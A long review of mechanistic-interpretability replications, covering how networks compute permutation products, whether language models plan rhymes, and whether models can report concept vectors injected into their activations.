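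With three objects, a neuron of this kind could work as follows. It adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

| Position | Number from b, if b sends object 1 here | Number from a, if a moves this position to position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |

Suppose b sends object 1 to position 2. If a then moves position 2 to position 3, the numbers are 0 and 0 and the neuron does not fire. If a moves position 1 to position 3 instead, they are 0 and 2 and the neuron fires. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when ab sends object 1 to position 3. A ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. When either neuron fires, the network lowers the score of every candidate that sends object 1 to position 3. Nine such tests, one for each pair of object and position, are enough to identify the product of two permutations of three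 objects. For five objects, 25 tests are enough.

Both accounts predict much the same logits. In the example with three objects, the trace is always one less than the number of objects that c and the right answer put in the same place:

| Difference between c and the right answer | Objects in the same place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Two objects swapped | 1 | 0 |
| All three moved round | 0 | −1 |

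This also holds for the standard representation of five objects. A network that counts agreements will therefore produce logits that look like traces, even if it never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces. They also showed why neurons that respond to cosets should have frequencies concentrated on a few representations, the pattern that had first suggested that networks multiply matrices.

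The ablations don't distinguish between the two accounts either. Removing ρ(ab) destroys performance under any account in which those directions carry the answer. Recovering the matrices from the neurons shows only that the information is present, as a successful probe would. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the evidence so far identifies a class of explanations that includes both accounts.

### The evidence for cosets

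Stander and colleagues found some evidence that favours cosets. Grouping permutations by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in more than 99.2% of neurons, and most of these neurons barely varied within a coset. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons tied to different but closely related cosets, which often share a representation. The matrix account doesn't predict either pattern. Apart from the sign, the team found no stored matrices or matrix multiplication.

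They also made changes for which the coset account has definite predictions:

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 22 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.8 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

In the last row, the network uses an absolute value, a function it was not trained with. An absolute value lets one neuron detect both positive and negative totals, so the coset account predicts that the network will improve. The loss fell by a factor of several million.

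Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these changes on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although different results could have refuted it. Even a surprising prediction that comes true is strong support only if it would probably have failed under the alternatives.

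### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues thought both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not specified the values neurons should take on each coset, and many possible values would make a network fail.

The missing piece was a set of points that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. For three objects, these are the corners of the triangle. In Wu and colleagues' account, each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, u and v, and computes

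ReLU[uᵀρ(a)d − dᵀρ(b)v]

where d is a fixed direction. Since ρ(b) can move v only to another corner, the second term depends only on where b sends v, which makes it constant on cosets. The same goes for the first term. The neuron is silent when ab sends v to u, as in the coset account. Its output weight for candidate c is −uᵀρ(c)v, which comes from the representation matrix. If all the pairs share the same d, their combined score depends only on how c differs from ab. The matrices and the cosets are therefore two aspects of one structure, and neither earlier team had mentioned the condition on d.

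To check this account, Wu and colleagues converted it into a proof of the network's accuracy:

1. They use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. They calculate how far the right answer leads in that network. The symmetry of the formula means that one input is enough to establish this for all of them.
3. They calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
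4. Wherever the lead exceeds that limit, the real network must be right.

A program could instead try all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which requires no understanding of the network. A proof based on the explanation supports the explanation if it guarantees high accuracy with less computation. On 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For roughly half they guaranteed nothing, and in many of those Wu and colleagues found a specific departure from the formula, such as a direction d that varied between neurons. A proof based on cosets alone gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network.

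That 0% does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the account left unspecified, and they accept that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. Success is much more informative than failure, because a false explanation cannot, except by luck, produce a valid guarantee of high accuracy with less computation than checking every input. Both of the earlier patterns, neurons confined to one representation and neurons constant on cosets, replicated in all 100 networks, including those that nobody could yet explain.

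### Other seeds and other groups

When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the permutations of five objects, the networks differed in which representations they learned and in how many. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and none of the networks learned the six-dimensional one. The team had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but one representation with 4 × 4 matrices was much more common than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the set of points each representation needs. The common one needs 5 points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons. Across the representations, the smaller the set, the more often networks learn the representation.

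This is a modest step from describing a finding to predicting it, but it predicts only tendencies, not the outcome of a particular training run. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations as an open problem, noting that researchers discover it only "after the fact". *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines theoretically whether training leads networks to a group's basic representations at all, and its title indicates that it does. Such a result would support the general claim about representations, but it wouldn't decide between matrix multiplication and cosets, because Wu and colleagues' neurons fit both descriptions.

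McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks will use exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they take the evidence about permutations from Stander and colleagues. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to multiplication modulo n, where multiplying by some numbers cannot be undone. Modulo 6, for example, 2 × 3 and 4 × 3 both give 0. The networks seem to divide the numbers into classes and use a version of the representation method within each. This account explains a substantial fraction of their logits.

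The finding that the general solution forms gradually, long before accuracy on new pairs jumps, has held up throughout the dispute. Nanda and colleagues found this by tracking how well a network would do with only its final key frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found the same sequence with permutations: the network memorised, then gradually formed the general solution, then removed what it had memorised. The measurement requires knowing which frequencies or representations carry the answer, but not how the network combines them, so it remains useful whichever mechanism is right.

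## Rhyme planning: from Claude 3.5 Haiku to small open models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, plans its rhymes. Other researchers can retrain a network that adds modulo 113, but they could not rerun this experiment because only Anthropic can look inside Haiku. They could only extend it to models with public weights, and most had to change the method as well.

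### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could plan such a line by settling on a likely last word first and writing towards it. The team instead expected Haiku to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

To find out, they replaced Haiku's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

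Such a trace describes the transcoder, so the team then steered Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one prompt token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line's wording to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

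Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku does not always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as selected successes that prove a mechanism exists. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows an inserted word, which could be much higher or lower than how often it plans one on its own.

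### A claim of replication, narrowed

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported in April that the position result replicated in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Steering worked at only one position in each model, but that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, not the newline. A note added in July withdrew the claim about which position it is but kept the claim that steering works at only one.

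In September, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, divided the original result into three claims:

- Steering works at a single position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first two claims are about localization, and the third is the core of the mechanism claim. The first claim alone could be true of a model that improvises its rhymes, since steering just before the rhyme would change the rhyme in any model.

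Jacopin describes the September study as a stress test, not a faithful reproduction, and almost every part of the procedure differed:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B |
| Transcoders | One, with 30 million features | Six public ones, the largest with 2.5 million |
| Choice of features | Traced back from a word Haiku had written | Searched for features whose output favors a rhyming word |
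| Prompt | Ends at the newline | Ends just before the rhyme in the main tests |
| Steering strength | Not reported | Eight values from 0.5 to 100 |

The choice of features matters most. Jacopin had no tool for tracing the public transcoders, so he looked for features that push the model towards saying a certain word. Such features may be good at producing "around" as the next word without being the ones that represent a plan to say it later. If they fail at the newline, the model might still have a plan there in another form.

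### One effective position

One test poem ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. Jacopin steered the model at each token in turn, suppressing features for the natural rhyme, "-out", and adding one for "around". In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that the study covered, steering worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the seventh.

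Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier pairings of a prompt with an injected feature. In 247 of them, injecting at the best position raised the injected word's probability to more than ten times its typical level across the prompt, and that position was always the last token. The location was very consistent, but the steering was less impressive, because the other 197 pairings had no detectable effect and only 28 raised the word's probability to 10% or more.

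The consistency may also have little to do with rhyme. Anything added to the residual stream at the last token can directly affect the next word, while a change at an earlier token can only affect it through attention. To test this, Jacopin replaced the chosen feature with random ones in the three combinations with the largest effects. Of the ten random features tried in each combination, 10, 9 and 6 strongly promoted their own top word at the last token. The rest had no such peak at any token. The location therefore reflects where an intervention has the most effect, whichever feature is used.

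The size of the effect did depend on the feature. No random feature gave the word it most promotes a probability above 0.3%, while the chosen features reached 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. Random directions did no better at producing the intended word. In the third combination, with Qwen3, the chosen feature's effect was only about four times as large as that of the best random one, and Jacopin does not count this result as evidence of control over the rhyme.

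The same intervention had no effect at the newline. With the strength set to 10, steering at the last token raised the probability of "around" to 45.7%, while steering at a newline left it at its unsteered value of about 5 in 100 million. Jacopin then examined every active feature at the newlines, on one prompt per combination, and counted those that favored the coming rhyme. In Gemma, these made up 0.00% of active features at newlines and 0.28% at tokens in the middle of a line. Three of the Qwen3 combinations had slightly higher rates at newlines, but the largest difference, 0.76% against 0.69%, is too small to suggest that the model keeps a plan there.

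This census also showed that the features Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the last token in all seven combinations. Suppressing an inactive feature removes nothing from the model and only adds another push, opposite to that feature's direction. So none of the main tests repeated the original intervention, in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed an active "rabbit" feature.

### How 33,860 times can be under 1%

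Jacopin sorts effects into three tiers by the injected word's final probability. An effect is behavioral at 10% or more, where the word has a real chance of appearing, and marginal from 0.1% to 10%. Below 0.1% it is "logit-only", meaning it is measurable but makes practically no difference to the text.

| Model | Features in transcoder | Poem's rhyme | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Tier |
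|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 0.000000048 | 0.482 | 9,974,880 | Behavioral |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 0.0000011 | 0.853 | 806,260 | Behavioral |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0091 | 33,860 | Marginal |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.000000029 | 0.0000045 | 157 | Logit-only |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.00000011 | 0.0000018 | 16.4 | Logit-only |
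| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000027 | 0.0000015 | 5.4 | Logit-only |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.00000021 | 0.00000082 | 3.8 | Logit-only |

In the third row, the injected word starts with a probability of 0.00000027. Multiplying this by 33,860 gives about 0.009, so the model still chooses something else more than 99% of the time. If the word had started at 1%, a ratio of 50 would have been enough to make it the most likely choice. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the starting probability. Lindsey and colleagues' 70% is not comparable with any number in this table because it is measured on finished lines.

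The ratio of 33,860 also depends on which feature was injected. Jacopin first used the feature that best represented the whole rhyme group, and the ratio was only 3.5. Using the feature closest to the target word, "myself", raised it almost ten-thousandfold. For the "-teen" poems, however, the feature representing the whole group worked better, by a factor of three. A researcher who tried only one feature could have reported a huge effect or little to none, depending on a choice that few papers describe.

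The transcoder also matters. The third and sixth rows have the same model, rhyme, target word and rule for choosing the feature, but their final probabilities differ by a factor of about 6,000. Jacopin draws the stronger conclusion that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder and not the model. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because the two transcoders with behavioral effects come from one developer and cover Gemma and Llama, while the others come from a second developer and cover only Qwen3. Their effects could differ because of the models, the transcoders or both.

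Other settings had smaller but still large effects. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25. Without the suppression, one Qwen3 combination kept 96% of its ratio and another kept about 7%. Even with identical weights, a change in the surrounding software lowered Llama's result from 0.777 to 0.687.

### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops one word before the rhyme gives the model no line to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a further test closer to the original, cutting the poem off at the newline after its third line, steering there, and letting the model write the fourth. The 8,640 lines were divided equally between no steering, suppression only, injection only, and both together. The table compares unsteered lines with those that had both:

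| Model and transcoder | Lines in each condition | Steered lines that open with the injected word | Unsteered lines with the new rhyme | Steered lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In a typical steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out," the injected word came first and the line still ended on the poem's own rhyme. In this test the newline is also the last token of the prompt, so steering there determines the next word, as it did before, but the effect is gone about six words later. The Qwen3 result adds little, because the injected word opened only one of the 180 steered lines.

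The rise from 21 to 38 in the first row comes partly from lines that end on "around" itself, the word that steering had inserted. Without them, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin also tried stricter counts, under which steering seems to reduce the new rhyme, from 17 lines to 0 in the strictest. That reversal is probably an artefact, because the strictest count excludes every line containing "around", which removes at least 703 of the 720 steered lines regardless of how they end.

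Jacopin estimates that the test would have detected the new rhyme if it had appeared in at least 1.3% of lines in the most sensitive combination, or 6.1% in the least sensitive. The test therefore rules out an effect near 70% for these features, but not for features that researchers might find by tracing.

A final experiment did not use the transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Activation patching replaced all the activations at the newline of one poem, in every layer, with those from the other, and Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. Chance could explain the difference, and the design could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The activations at the two newlines did differ, so they contained some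 information about the preceding word, but Gemma didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

This is the best evidence in the study, because no choice of features or strength can explain the failure. It covers only one model, since Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work. It also leaves the last word of the third line unchanged, and Gemma could still attend directly to that word while writing the fourth. The experiment therefore rules out the newline as an important site, but it doesn't rule out a plan located elsewhere.

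### The last word of the first line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for such a site in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They did without transcoders and used a simple steering vector. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they computed

v = 1.5 × (average activation for lines ending in "-ain" − average activation for lines ending in "-ick")

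and added v at a single token. They used 85 lines per rhyme to calculate the averages and tested the result on 20 others, with 50 continuations each.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the newline had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 27B, blocking later tokens from attending to just the last word or just the newline left rhyming largely intact, but blocking attention to both disrupted it.

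Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar result with activation patching. They swapped activations between prompts such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme. With all layers patched at once, four of their 14 models gave these rates:

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
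| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the newline. In Gemma 3 27B, the information moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30, and most of it passes through five attention heads. Yet probes could also read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. A researcher who relied on probes would have reported that the newline result replicates in all three families.

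The high rates at the last word could occur without planning. Changing "fright" to "fear" inside the model changes what the next line should rhyme with, and a model that selected the rhyme only at the last word would still match the new sound. Evidence of planning therefore has to come from the words between "fright" and the last word of the next line.

To test the words before the rhyme, Maar and colleagues took second lines their models had written, removed the final word, and had the model complete each line without seeing the first. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" suggests "trick" even without the preceding line about bricks. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and when the lines had been written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often. So even models with 1 billion parameters choose some words to fit a later rhyme.

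### Planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, stayed closer to the original method. They traced features in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but their transcoders each covered one layer and were not cross-layer, as Jacopin describes them. They also set a stricter standard for planning. A model must represent a future word in a way that causes the model to produce it (forward planning), and the same representation must make the model prepare for that word (backward planning).

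The clearest case involved planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped models that had been getting the article wrong.

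Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest model. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. The circuits suggest this is because Qwen3 mostly begins the second line with little planning for how it will end. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen activated those features early, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

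This appears to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who found preparation for the rhyme in Qwen3 as well, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose its last word, so the model could find the rhyme whether or not the preceding words helped. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes a small amount of help from those words easier to detect. Both results would follow if Qwen3 prepares for its rhymes only slightly.

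### Size, tools or no plan

Jacopin considers three explanations for the difference from Haiku. One is size, since Jacopin thinks Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in the study. Hanna and Ameisen's results support a general link between size and planning, and most of Maar and colleagues' measures also rise with size. In Jacopin's own comparison, Qwen3 0.6B responded more strongly than Qwen3 1.7B, but this is only weak evidence against such a link because both effects were far too small to change the text.

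However, size alone does not explain which models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B uses it, but Llama 3.1 70B does not. Within Gemma 3, the newline has no effect at 12 billion parameters and a large effect at 27 billion, so size may matter in combination with some unidentified aspect of how Google builds or trains these models. Post-training may also matter. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models, and Jacopin tested only models without instruction tuning.

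The second explanation is that the transcoders or the search for features missed the plan. This was a serious objection to Jacopin's steering results. But Jacopin and Ma and Rui also ran patching experiments without a transcoder, and they agree that most open models do not rely on the newline. The objection is also weaker for Qwen3, where Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets much as Lindsey and colleagues had. In the 14-billion-parameter model, most circuits relied on the rhyming sound, and only a few included features for a particular word before it appeared. Jacopin could not trace features in Gemma or Llama, so a plan for a particular word might still have gone undetected in those models.

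The third is that small models improvise. Jacopin stated this as a finding in an earlier version of the September paper and withdrew it after reviewers pointed out that failing to find a plan does not show that there isn't one. Maar and colleagues' results count against pure improvisation, since the rhyme affects earlier words even in the smallest models. A weaker version fits the evidence better. In small models, the rhyming sound seems to be available at the end of the first line and to influence the wording of the next line somewhat, but the models don't seem to select a particular rhyming word before starting that line.

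Planning only the rhyme sound would be less than what Lindsey and colleagues described in Haiku, where the features stood for the words "rabbit" and "habit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" rather than "light", which rhyme with each other, they could change the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The larger model, whose newline also affects the rhyme, is therefore the most promising place to look for the full mechanism. Researchers could trace its features back from a completed rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and check whether any at the newline stand for the word the model goes on to write.

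## Models that report concepts injected into their activations

In the rhyme study, injecting "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku changed what the model wrote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) later tested whether models can report such injections. Lindsey added the direction for a concept to the activations of several Claude models and asked each whether it detected an "injected thought". The best models answered yes and named the right concept about 20% of the time. As with the rhymes, outside researchers could only extend the test to open models. Their conclusions conflict, partly because they count different things as success.

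### What counted as success

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a thought about some word on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

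Because the injection continues while the model answers, the model might start writing about bread and work out from its own words that something is wrong. Lindsey therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, check that each answer was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes an answer in which the model denied detecting anything, referred to "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

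Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced evenly through each model, with 50 trials per combination. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and in Opus 4.1 success peaked sharply at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Weaker injections usually went undetected, and stronger ones made the answers incoherent. With "vegetables" injected, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The 20% success rate is therefore the best result from a search over layers and strengths. Even without that selection, 10 successes in 50 trials would be compatible with a true rate between 11% and 33%.

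The other released Claude models succeeded less often, with no clear relation to their general ability. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, also gave many, and none succeeded more often than it gave false alarms. A high rate of "yes" answers therefore can't be interpreted without the rate on uninjected trials.

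Lindsey makes a cautious claim about mechanism. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and could not be inferred from the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love" rather than just an impulse to write "love". Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that this last condition is met, and most of the later dispute is about it.

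### Two results from Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B with two vectors, one for love and one for text in capital letters. The main sweep covered five strengths at layer 84 of 126, about the same relative depth as the best layer in Claude. None of the 400 injected trials met Lindsey's criteria, and none of the 80 uninjected trials produced a false alarm. Further sweeps at layers 70, 90 and 100, and with finer steps in strength, also produced no successes. Llama wrote coherently at low strengths but did not mention the concept, and by the time the injection was strong enough for it to name the concept, it was writing nonsense.

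Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts and got a positive result. Depending on the layer, Llama reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of its usable answers and named the concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 trials.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Lederman and Mahowald's two rates were both highest at the layer they label 30 and lowest at those labelled 70 and 80. Whether the labels are layer numbers or percentages of depth, the null sweep started well beyond the best layer and covered a region where the effect is weak. If the true success rate there were 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent answers from their rates and told their grader to accept loosely related words.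 The null sweep tested only two concepts, on a compressed version of the model.

The null result is good evidence that Claude's best depth and success rate don't carry over to every large model with assistant training, but weak evidence that Llama can't detect injections. The best layer also differs in other models. In Qwen3 235B, detection peaked at the layer labelled 30 and naming at the layer labelled 70. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best combined result for Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62.

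### Detecting without naming

Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3 and Llama claimed to detect an injected concept but named the wrong one, their answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. Qwen3 named "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 such cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should resemble the injected concept rather than follow this pattern.

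Two interventions changed naming without changing detection much. In Lindsey's prompt, the model's first reply is a prewritten "Ok". Replacing it with the injected word, such as "Bread", raised correct naming in Qwen3 by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the replacement caused no false alarms. Switching off the injection before the model answered left detection almost the same but greatly reduced mentions of the right concept when the injection was in later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong guesses, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12.

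Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is. Continued steering makes the right guess more likely. This fits their evidence well, and it explains why a strict criterion gives such different results from a loose one:

| Model | Claims detection | Claims detection and names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, best setting | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
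| Llama 3.1 405B, two concepts | – | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 821 concepts | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 47% | 0% | 0% |

The Gemma rows come from Macar and colleagues, who removed a direction in the activations that controls refusals. The last row comes from a small repeat, *Same size, different mind*, and shows the disagreement most clearly. The model fails completely by Lindsey's criteria, but it answers yes in almost half of the trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. In the same repeat, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has the same number of parameters but different training, named the concept 2.3% of the time.

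### Changes in the odds of "yes"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switched the injection off, and asked about it in the next turn. They read the probability of "yes" directly from the model, so the model could meet their criterion while still answering no. Since the injection had ended, any effect had to come from what the model had stored while processing the first turn.

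With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, or on average one extra "yes" per 1,000 sampled answers. When the prompt also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Logit inspection showed a stronger signal in the middle layers. The signal peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and the last few layers reduced it.

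The size of this effect depends heavily on the prompt. A prompt that gave a passage of meaningless Latin and then asked only whether some concept seemed salient produced 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model gave false alarms 97% of the time. A second team should therefore expect to find some shift in an open model, but it has little reason to expect 39.9%, or even the same ranking of prompts.

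### Is it only a bias toward "yes"?

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it appears, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model introspects. More generally, an intervention can cause an accurate report without acting through the state being reported, a problem that Macar and colleagues describe and Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Detection of an injection is harder to explain this way, because the concept of bread has no obvious connection with having received one. But a vector could also produce "yes" by making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

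Lindsey tested for a bias toward answering "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" did not rise. Lederman and Mahowald got similar results in Qwen3 and Llama, apart from a few questions, but then wrote controls that more closely resembled the original prompt. At one setting, Qwen3 claimed in 29% of answers to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection more often than either at that setting, so the bias explains only part of the effect there.

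Lederman and Mahowald also asked the injected model whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as when asked about itself, which suggests only a bias tied to this kind of prompt. At some early layers, it answered yes much more often when asked about itself. They first took this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states, but withdrew that interpretation after further tests. The prompt about another model was longer, and similarly long prompts about the model itself also lowered the rate. A shorter prompt about another model left a smaller gap.

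Counting answers may also hide a bias, because the same logit change shifts a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. If an injection raises the logit for "yes" by 5, a 5% probability of "yes" rises to 89%, but a 0.005% probability rises to only 0.7%. A factual question can therefore seem unaffected because the model was already so sure of the answer.

In *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan compared logits instead, using 14 open models. Averaged over the models, injection moved answers to the detection question toward "yes" by only 0.013 logits more than it moved answers to questions such as whether the Earth is flat, but this difference ranged from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. Sridharan then used questions whose correct answer is yes. Across individual questions, injection tended to push confident "yes" answers toward "no" and confident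 "no" answers toward "yes", which looks more like a loss of confidence than a bias toward agreement.

In another test, Sridharan named a specific concept in the question and injected a vector that either matched it or did not. Matching made no statistically significant difference in any of the 14 models. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection does not depend on content.

Pearson-Vogel replied that Sridharan's experiment differed from her team's because it kept the injection running while the model answered. Her team's strongest evidence for access to content comes from asking the model, after the injection has ended, to pick the injected concept by number from a shuffled list. Making the model more likely to say "bread" would not help it choose the right number. At layer 62, with the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible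 3.17. The model picked some concepts reliably but never picked cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

Their noise control is better evidence against a general loss of confidence. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. Both used the same question and the same starting probability, which avoids the problem with factual controls. Lindsey also found random vectors less effective in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither result rules out a loss of confidence that occurs only when the injected vector lies along directions the model normally uses.

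### What the detection circuit can settle

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Using transcoders, they found features, which they call gates, that normally push the answer toward "no". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their uninjected values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' injected values into an uninjected run produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. Naming the injected concept relied mostly on different, later layers.

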